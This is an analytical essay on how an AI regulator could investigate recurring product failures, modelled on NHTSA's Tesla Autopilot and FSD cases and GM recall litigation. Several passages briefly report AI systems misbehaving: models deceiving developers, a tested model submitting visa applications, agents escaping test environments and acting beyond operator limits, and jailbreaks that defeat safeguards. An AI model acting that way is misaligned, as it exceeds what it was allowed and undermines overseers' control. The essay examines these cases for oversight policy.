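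Complaints to the FTC name the company and come straight from users, but there are few of them. In 2025, WIRED obtained the complaints that mentioned ChatGPT and found about 200 over roughly two and a half years. Many concerned routine matters such as cancelling a subscription, and only a handful described delusions or paranoia. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week. ChatGPT may not have caused any of their symptoms, but an agency that relied on complaints would have had almost no idea how many conversations with such signs there were to examine.

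The reporting ratio could help an AI agency because the agency can calculate it without knowing how many people use each product. If 3 per cent of the complaints about one chatbot mention delusions, against 1 per cent for its rivals, the ratio is 3, as in the drug example. But this works only with many complaints about several products, all coded the same way. With only a handful of relevant complaints, one newspaper article could prompt enough new ones to double the ratio.

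*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events in AI, partly because existing regulators might already have the authority to deal with many of the problems it uncovered. A law California passed later that year requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Do AI companies have to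 disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

In the EU, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, makers of products such as hiring tools will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law.

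Both laws set a high threshold for reporting, which makes them less useful for narrow cases. An agency looking for a recurring failure needs reports of minor incidents. But if a chatbot tells a thousand users that their relatives are poisoning them, and nobody comes to serious harm, neither law clearly requires a report. If one of those users later attacks a relative, the company has to decide whether the chatbot contributed.

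Other American reporting duties depend on particular kinds of harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But as Merken and Scarcella explain, a company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

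In October 2026 the White House tried to close this gap through its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to report incidents involving their models at once and to remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the demand to Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They put Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, in charge of building a reporting system. But their first formal meeting did not discuss any new law or rule, and a company that did not report an incident would not necessarily have broken any law.

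The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that comes closer to what a narrow case needs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so they could reveal a pattern sooner.

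The guidance also has limits. It is voluntary, and when an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, it does not treat the control incident as the main problem. It leaves a common severity score to future work and advises organisations to set their own criteria for now. An agency will struggle to rank reports from two companies if one company rates as "severe" what the other rates as "moderate".

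### Learning from reports and punishing on them

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards didn't work. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Lawyers can also compare a report with what the company has told investors and customers, a risk described in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). A company that expects this will report late, or write as little as it can. AI developers have already often taken weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out of their test environments, and sometimes did so only after outside researchers had found the cases (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026).

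The White House seemed to change its approach within a month of its demand. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In November, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that task force officials had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents.

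It is hard to tell exactly who was to benefit, because the meeting was private and Eastland's account comes from an unnamed official. Reuters, citing an administration statement, reported that the task force had discussed protecting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks and vulnerabilities. Protecting those providers is quite different from protecting AI developers, because a bank that an AI agent breaks into is a victim, while the agent's developer may be responsible for the break-in.

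*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) describes a December White House memo that tells agencies to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and eases liability for companies. The government fears it knows too little about the growing threats, according to Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The memo may be a formal written version of the November advice, but it covers cyber threats, so it probably offers little to a company whose chatbot reinforces delusions.

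Some proposals before Congress would limit liability, while others would expand it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the liability protections in an existing law on sharing cyber threats until 2035. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC opposes a Senate proposal to limit both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents.

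Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which shares the reports so that others can learn from them. NASA removes names first and has no power to penalise pilots. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the aviation regulator has found in violation within the past five years.

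AI agencies can copy only part of this. A pilot who admits a mistake gains nothing from repeating it, but an AI company may keep earning money from the product that failed. If an agency made a general promise not to act on reported failures, the company could report one, leave the product unchanged and be safer from enforcement than before.

Vehicle regulators have instead penalized companies for failing to report incidents fully. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, largely for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over eleven years. In 2024 NHTSA fined the robotaxi company Cruise $1.5 million because its early reports of a crash in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Penalties like these make hiding an incident riskier than reporting it, if the agency has another way to find out. Complaints, researchers and whistleblowers therefore still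 matter when reporting is compulsory.

It is probably best to waive or reduce the penalty for a company that reports a recurring failure promptly and fully, while keeping the power to make it fix the product. NHTSA can already seek a recall without proving wrongdoing. The waiver should not cover a failure that the company has reported before and left unrepaired. A blanket 12-month limit on liability would cover those failures too, so the agency could have less power to stop a pattern even though the reports had made it much clearer.

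## How an investigation proceeds, shown by the Tesla cases

When a signal looks serious enough, NHTSA can open a case. A full case has six stages: screening, a preliminary evaluation, an information request to the maker, an engineering analysis, a recall, and a check on whether the remedy worked. The agency needs to know more at each stage, and many cases end early.

Tesla has been through all six. Besides FSD, it sells Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Since 2021, NHTSA has opened a series of cases on these systems. Most of the cases each concern one specific failure, so they are a fair test of whether narrow cases are tractable.

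### Screening

At this stage the agency needs only a pattern worth examining, and it has strong powers to look for one. NHTSA issued its standing order on crash reports, the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), under the same section of the vehicle safety law that lets it demand records from a single company before any case exists. In April 2021 NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a list of questions it had to answer, while telling the company that it was not opening a formal investigation. Tesla's answers later added two crashes to the agency's count.

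Members of the public can also start the process with a petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days. The person who complained about robotaxis in school zones sent three links to video footage, and NHTSA opened a file 16 days after receiving them.

Screening can include fieldwork. Before opening the red-light case, NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, and learned that several of the incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. That suggested the failure was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection, but the agency's case covers the behaviour everywhere.

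### From parked fire engines to inattentive drivers

NHTSA's first Autopilot case covered a broad subject, "automatic vehicle control systems". The agency opened it in 2016, after a Tesla drove into a crossing truck in Florida and the Tesla's driver died, and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect.

The next case started from a much narrower problem. On 13 August 2021 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flares, cones or flashing lights. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) defines the problem as "Subject vehicle crashes with in-road or roadside first responders." The evaluation covered an estimated 765,000 cars. But in the same document the agency said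 it would also assess how Autopilot monitors drivers and keeps them engaged, so investigators could ask about driver attention from the first day.

In a preliminary evaluation, the agency must determine how often a failure happens, how much harm it does and whether it warrants further investigation. Within a month NHTSA had asked Tesla and twelve other makers for production figures, incident data and details of how their comparable systems worked. In October it asked Tesla about a software update meant to help cars detect emergency lights in the dark. *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022) reports that the agency wanted to know why Tesla had not issued a recall instead. It also demanded information about Tesla's non-disclosure agreements with drivers testing FSD, because these might discourage them from reporting problems.

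By June 2022, investigators had dropped one crash, because the vehicle the Tesla hit had been parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others, for a total of 16. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

In all 11 crashes with detailed records, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars had shown no attention warning until the last minute before the crash. These drivers had apparently passed Tesla's attention test without paying attention. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it wrote in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a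 defect, particularly if the maker could have foreseen it.

An engineering analysis has to explain the failure well enough to support a recall. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, often on a wet road. In 111, the driver had switched off the steering assistance by accident, and the car drifted out of its lane.

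For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. In a set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash.

The agency did all this without a reliable crash rate. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of police-recorded crashes. Investigators therefore compared designs. In the rival cars they tested, lane-centring paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver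 Controls* (2024) that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did much of the driving. The agency found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

### The 2023 recall and the check on it

The agency raised its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings that began on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In most recalls that NHTSA influences, the company files the recall itself. If Tesla had refused, the agency could have ordered a recall, but it might then have had to prove the defect in court.

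The remedy was a software update with five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings and moved them higher on the screen in some models. It made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that turned off cruise control when a driver overrode the steering, so that the car would slow noticeably and the driver would realise Autopilot was no longer steering.

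NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day, the stage at which it checks a remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. They fell into the same three groups as before: nine frontal crashes, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the remedy failed, because it might have prevented many more. The agency's test results are more worrying. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers could find no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis had gone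 into showing that the fixes would improve safety.

Tesla had also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce hydroplaning crashes and another for collisions in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall, and in its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) it asked why Tesla had left the updates out of it. It also demanded weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and any estimate Tesla had made of how many crashes the optional setting would prevent. With those figures, NHTSA could compare crash rates before and after the remedy. More than two and a half years later, it does not appear to have published a result.

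### FSD in poor visibility

The visibility case started with even fewer incidents. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024, based on four crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla reported the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras' view is poor.

By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes and had focused the investigation on that software's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also described limits in how it stored and labelled crash data, which the agency thought could have hidden other such crashes. On 18 March the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers 3,203,754 cars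 according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, which cover much more than the warning software. In 2021 Tesla had begun to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), investigators demand everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which they consider relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek (2026) takes this to mean that the investigation is aimed at the decision to drop radar. That may overstate it, since the alleged defect is still a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. But if cameras can't reliably detect when visibility is too poor for them, it would be hard to fix the warning without revisiting the choice of sensors.

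In the same letter, the agency asked how Tesla trained the warning software, including how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used. It also asked how often the software missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm. A system tuned to produce fewer false alarms will usually miss more real problems. Investigators also asked why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

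They then listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Finally, they asked what drivers may do with their hands while FSD is on, and what kinds of misuse Tesla considered when designing the system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including the one about radar, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The case still appears to be open. The agency's remaining options are to close it or press for a recall.

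### Traffic violations and the December 2025 letter

Tesla had recalled FSD over traffic violations twice before the 2025 case. In early 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars with a feature that let them roll through stop signs. A year later it recalled about 363,000 cars for several faults at intersections, including driving straight on from a turn-only lane. That behaviour is also part of the alleged defect in the current case.

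When NHTSA opened the current case, on "Traffic safety law violations", its evidence included six crashes in which a car had entered an intersection against a red light. Four of the crashes injured people. Some of the cars had stopped completely and then started again while the light was still red.

By December the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44, along with 14 crash reports and four media reports. The letter it sent that month also widened the definition. Under NHTSA's wording, FSD can fail by responding to a signal in a way that "may constitute a traffic violation", or by not giving the driver an adequate warning of what it is about to do. The letter has 11 numbered requests:

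1. How many cars have FSD, with the hardware, software and FSD history of each.
2. The miles, days and trips driven with FSD on and off, month by month.
3. How many complaints, field reports, crashes, damage claims, arbitrations and lawsuits may relate to the defect.
4. For each of these, 33 details such as software version, location and speed at the first alert, plus logs and video.
5. For each crash, a timeline and Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.
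6. How much each car in an incident had used FSD beforehand.
7. Every warning FSD gives when it does something that may break a traffic law.
8. All tests and studies of the problem, including drafts and planned work.
9. Every related change to the system, including any due in the next 120 days, and whether Tesla will file a recall over it.
10. How the system works, including what it does when its map and its cameras disagree.
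11. Tesla's own assessment of the causes and the risk.

Request 2 provides the denominator that the incident reports lack. Through Requests 8 and 11, the agency learns what Tesla already knows and doesn't have to discover it alone. A company that doesn't answer promptly and fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

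The letter set a deadline of 19 January 2026, but NHTSA gave Tesla more time for most of the requests. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records the company's reasons. Tesla still had thousands of records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, and was also answering two other large requests, one about late crash reports and one about door handles. Once it had found the relevant incidents, it expected to process ten a week. At that rate, the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take about eight weeks if each described a separate incident.

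Tesla then got more extensions, until 9 March for crash data such as video, as Electrek (2026) reported, and until 13 April for information on its tests and software changes. NHTSA noted that, by agreement, this last batch would cover only the current, supervised version of FSD. The agency accepted a narrower answer, perhaps to get it sooner. It granted another extension on 20 March. Fourteen months after it opened, the case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation.

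### Gaps in the safety data

NHTSA gets mileage only after it opens a case, so screeners have to choose cases without it. In a letter of 16 June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require mileage from every company that reports crashes. They also wanted reports of traffic violations, sudden stops and blocked emergency vehicles, even when there was no crash. Such reports would probably have helped the agency see the red-light pattern sooner.

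The senators also objected to how Tesla calculates its safety figures. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla also compares crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with national figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Both choices make FSD look safer. NHTSA answered that it designed crash reporting as an early warning of defects and never meant it to rank companies, a response the senators quote and reject. It is a reasonable defence of the order, but it leaves people outside Tesla unable to check the company's claims.

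Reports can also be late or hard to use. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of delays in Tesla's crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection fault, which it said it had fixed. The senators complained that Tesla also routinely redacts crash details as confidential. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in August 2026 that killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In its redacted federal report, Tesla marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". This doesn't show that the system caused the crash, and the redactions make it hard for anyone outside NHTSA and Tesla to tell whether it did.

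### How tractable the cases have been

| Case | Opened | Evidence at opening | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and emergency vehicles | August 2021 | 11 crashes, one death | Upgraded after 10 months, recall after 28 |
| Autopilot and unexpected braking | February 2022 | 354 complaints | Closed without a recall |
| Adequacy of the Autopilot recall | April 2024 | 20 crashes in updated cars | No published result |
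| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 4 crashes, one death | Upgraded after 17 months, apparently open |
| FSD and traffic law | October 2025 | 58 incidents, 14 crashes | Apparently still a preliminary evaluation |

NHTSA can open a case after only a few incidents, and their severity matters more than their number. It began an engineering analysis after four crashes, but not after 354 complaints about sudden braking. NHTSA closed the braking case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind. It added that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists.

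The agency also closed a case on a feature that lets owners move a parked car with their phone. The 159 incidents in the case were minor and happened at low speed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla's remote parking crashes*. Electrek reported that Tesla issued six software updates while the case was open. The investigation may well have prompted these repairs, although without a recall Tesla had no duty to notify owners of a defect.

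These investigations are slow. According to Krisher, NHTSA usually decides whether to seek a recall within a year of starting an engineering analysis. The Autopilot recall came 18 months into that stage, and nearly six years after the earliest crash in the investigation. Some of the delay occurs because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence and has to search it by hand. A narrower request would shorten that search, but a company could still take months to answer.

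The number of staff required is harder to measure. NHTSA names one investigator, one reviewer and one approving official for each case, but does not say how many others worked on it. In the Autopilot case, the agency also drew on human factors specialists and its vehicle test centre, and reviewed 446 crashes in depth using whatever video, logs and other records existed. A small team can open a case like this but would probably need a lot of help to finish it.

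The most important measure of a narrow start is whether it leads to the deeper cause, and the Tesla record can be read two ways. In the favourable reading, the cases built on one another. Investigators began with crashes into parked fire engines and ended with a recall covering how Autopilot supervises every driver. They have since examined driver supervision in both FSD cases. The traffic case focuses on whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no chance to supervise it. The visibility case began with glare and fog and now covers sensors, advertising and misuse.

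On the less favourable reading, the agency has dealt with one symptom at a time. It could have learned that Tesla's drivers were not paying attention without waiting for crashes into fire engines, because the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, had already recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring. The narrow definition also left out some crashes. Of the 956 crashes they tallied, investigators put 75 that involved the test version of FSD in a separate category, outside the 467 on which they based their findings. One of the 75 was fatal. The recall query also excludes FSD. NHTSA opened its visibility case more than a year after the tally ended, with a different investigator and reviewer, and had to send Tesla a new set of questions.

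The favourable reading fits the Autopilot case, but the other is more accurate for Tesla's systems as a whole. Starting with a broader investigation would not necessarily have worked better. The 2016 case had a broad subject, and the agency closed it in under seven months without finding a defect. It had far less evidence then, so the comparison is loose. The 2021 case got further partly because the agency had a pattern that Tesla could not easily explain away, and partly because it had included driver attention in the scope from the start. An AI agency could do the same by opening a case on one failure and stating in the same document which wider cause it intends to examine.

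## What an agency must prove in court

Tesla filed its Autopilot recall itself, so NHTSA never had to defend its findings in court. When a manufacturer defies a recall order, the government must sue to enforce it, and the court considers all the evidence from scratch. The government has to show that a defect probably exists and that it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. Three appeals over General Motors vehicles, decided between 1975 and 1988, settled much of what counts as proof.

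### Broken wheels and overloaded trucks

In the early 1960s, GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. GM said owners were overloading the trucks, often with large camper bodies. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. Its statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 broken wheels if it had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure.

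The federal appeals court in Washington held in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*, that a vehicle or part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen, but excludes ordinary ageing and wear. The court rejected the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures amounted to a defect, whatever had caused them. It also rejected GM's argument that a failure should count only if the owner had kept within the weight limits in the manual.

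A "significant" number of failures must be more than trivial, but it need not be a large share of the parts produced. A judge should consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much safety depends on the part. The government does not have to explain why the part failed. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures, and the court presumes that they happened in normal use.

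The maker can then try to prove that owners abused the product or neglected its maintenance in ways it could not have foreseen. Some of the government's own witnesses gave evidence that supported this defence for GM. One had loaded a truck to a total weight of 9,700 pounds, when the limits for these trucks ranged from 5,500 to 6,700. The appeals court therefore overturned the government's victory and sent the case back.

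GM would still have had a hard time at trial. A plate on every truck gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds, and a GM brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a boat. GM's own lawyer had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

Under *Wheels*, what a maker should have foreseen depends partly on what it told owners the vehicle could do. A company that says its system can drive in a whiteout will struggle to argue that it never expected drivers to try. This may be one reason NHTSA asked Tesla about 15 public statements in its visibility case.

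### Steering arms that broke at low speed

The next appeal was about how much danger a defect must create. In 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, a steering part called the pitman arm could snap, leaving the driver unable to steer. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for the adjacent model years, and on appeal it did not dispute that the arm was defective.

GM argued instead that the arms broke only in parking and other slow manoeuvres, so the risk was small. Its expert predicted that the cars still on the road, about 40,000 of them, would cause two more injuries, and put the chance of a death at under 1 per cent. The trial judge ruled for GM.

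The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*. It relied on the replacement sales and two other undisputed facts: pitman arms had broken while people were driving, and a driver loses control when one breaks. The court found that these facts together showed an unreasonable risk, although nobody had reported a death or injury.

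Evidence from the trial suggests that the failure was dangerous even at low speed because a typical driver could not brake in time. In a test turn at 5 miles per hour, the car entered the opposing lane just over a second after the arm separated. An expert on human reactions estimated that a typical driver would take more than 1.6 seconds to start braking. Similarly, NHTSA is telling Tesla to say whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash involving FSD.

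Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part and would have let GM try again to show that the failures were harmless. But he did not accept the lack of injury reports as proof of safety. GM had known early on that the arms were failing unusually often, and it could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when an arm failed. If the case had come up when the cars were new, the government could have won "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

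*Pitman Arms* partly weakens the objection that narrow cases have to wait for victims, because the government had to show failures but not casualties. The government also used a kind of indirect evidence that an AI agency could use. A company's records may show how often drivers take over from the software, or how often engineers have had to patch the same fault. The agency could then compare one version of the product with earlier and later versions, as the government compared model years.

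### Why the government lost the X-car case

Owners of GM's 1980 X-cars, compact models with front-wheel drive, complained that the rear wheels locked when they braked, which sent the car into a spin. The government sued GM in August 1983. The trial took 113 days in court, with 33 witnesses and 3,694 exhibits, and the judge ruled for GM in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987). The government appealed and lost again in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1988).

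A wheel locks when the brakes hold it harder than the tyre can grip the road, so any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery surface. A car whose rear wheels lock first is more likely to spin, but it also stops in a shorter distance, and many makers designed their cars that way. The government therefore had to prove that X-cars skidded prematurely, meaning in circumstances where a car without a defect would not have skidded, and a count of skids could not show that.

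The government had no broken part and no engineering explanation, so it relied on circumstantial evidence. Twelve drivers testified in person and another 41 gave depositions. NHTSA said it had received more than 4,000 similar complaints. Internal GM documents showed that test drivers had reported rear-wheel lock-up before the cars went on sale, and that senior managers had heard the problem was unresolved.

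The trial judge accepted that the drivers had skidded as they described. But the drivers could not know whether a skid was premature, because that depends on how hard they pressed the pedal and on the tyres, the slope and the road surface. More than 80 per cent of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

The government also argued that people complained about X-cars far more than about other cars. NHTSA had damaged this evidence itself in January 1983, when it gave the television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control. An estimated 53 million people saw the film. NHTSA did not tell the networks that the test surface was slippery, or that the driver had been told not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid.

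In the next two weeks GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding X-cars than in the previous three and a half years. In the sample of complaints that NHTSA had classified as consistent with rear-wheel lock-up, 91 per cent mentioned the publicity. By then GM had recalled some X-cars and changed their brakes. Owners of the 611,651 cars in the configuration that remained on the road had filed only 124 complaints before the broadcast, or about 20 per 100,000 cars. That was slightly below the rate for some older Dodges and Plymouths that NHTSA had investigated for the same problem without finding a defect.

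The most damaging evidence came from peer comparison, which measures a product's failure rate against that of similar products from other makers. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars were no more likely than the others to lock their rear wheels first, and NHTSA's own tests showed the same. No test reproduced the kind of skid the drivers had described.

The appeals court kept its ruling narrow. It said complaints alone might be enough in another case and that the government still did not have to provide an engineering explanation. But when the rest of the evidence is circumstantial, a judge may count the lack of one against the government.

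The court also mentioned an earlier investigation of Ford cars that slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA claimed to have more than 23,000 reports of this but settled without a recall, partly because the driver's own actions seemed critical to the failures. Even a large number of complaints may therefore prove little if something other than the product could explain them.

### Applying the rulings to AI

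NHTSA considers software covered by the same law. According to the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, NHTSA (2016) reminded companies in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies that it need not identify a root cause and that a small number of failures could be enough.

Proof by performance suits AI well. Engineers may be unable to say why a neural network drove through a red light, but under *Wheels* the government can win without knowing why. Software also doesn't wear out, so the maker can't blame wear, one of the usual explanations for a failure. *Wheels* interprets a vehicle statute and does not bind a court hearing a case about a chatbot, but an agency could still make the same argument in court about any system nobody fully understands.

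The X-car case shows that the agency must choose its failure carefully. A car entering a junction on red is closer to a broken wheel than to a skid, because a judge can see that something went wrong without hearing how rival cars behave. A chatbot user's psychosis is more like a skid, because it has many possible causes. The chatbot's answers are much better evidence. If a transcript shows the chatbot agreeing that a user's relatives are poisoning them, investigators can prove the failure without first proving how it affected the user. An agency therefore starts with an easier case if it defines its failure class by the product's behaviour rather than by the harm.

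AI companies also keep records that GM never had. Investigators could not reconstruct how hard an X-car driver had pressed the brake, but they can often learn from Tesla's logs and video what the car detected and when the driver reacted. These records help the agency answer the company's most obvious defence, that the driver should have stepped in. *Wheels* favours the agency here, because a maker can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention. The Ford settlement shows that the agency can still lose confidence in a case when driver and machine both contribute to an accident. If the company kept the data, the agency can at least establish what each of them did.

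For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of gross overloading is probably a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the model's safeguards. If one user works through dozens of prompts until the model gives a dangerous answer, the company can reasonably argue that this was not normal use. The defence weakens if the successful prompt circulates online and thousands of people copy it. By then the company can foresee the misuse, and under the approach in *Wheels* it would have to prove that it could not.

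### Failures that every maker shares

Suppose investigators hold 2,000 test conversations with each chatbot on the market. One chatbot reinforces delusions in 60 of its conversations, while its rivals average 20. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the agency has good evidence that this product is worse than it needs to be. But if every chatbot reinforces delusions in 60 conversations, each company can say that its product is as good as any other. Chatbots could easily have similar failure rates, because AI companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

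In the X-car case, the D.C. Circuit compared the cars with other makers' cars to judge whether the X-cars or something else had caused the skids. Mashaw and Harfst read the decision as a warning against using a recall to attack a weakness common to the whole industry. They think the court wanted NHTSA to address such a weakness through a general rule, but the court did not quite say so. If every maker's wheels snapped, drivers would still be in danger, and under *Wheels* the failure rates of comparable parts are only one consideration.

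Their reading is more persuasive when the failure is a matter of degree. Every car skids sometimes and every chatbot agrees with its users sometimes, so someone has to decide how much is too much. A rule can set that limit for all companies at once and give them advance notice. NHTSA did this for brakes. Shortly before the X-car trial ended, it proposed a standard requiring the front wheels to lock before the rear ones, and it adopted a version in 1995.

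A rule for AI would need a test. US vehicle law requires safety standards to be objective, which courts have taken to mean that the same test, repeated under the same conditions, must give the same result. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a rule would probably have to limit how often it fails over many conversations. A fixed test is also easy to cheat. Mashaw and Harfst point out that a company could program a self-driving car to pass a known test, and passing would then be weak evidence of how the car drives elsewhere. NHTSA has suggested that it might ask Congress to clarify that objective tests can also be realistic.

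### Whether courts pushed NHTSA from rules to recalls

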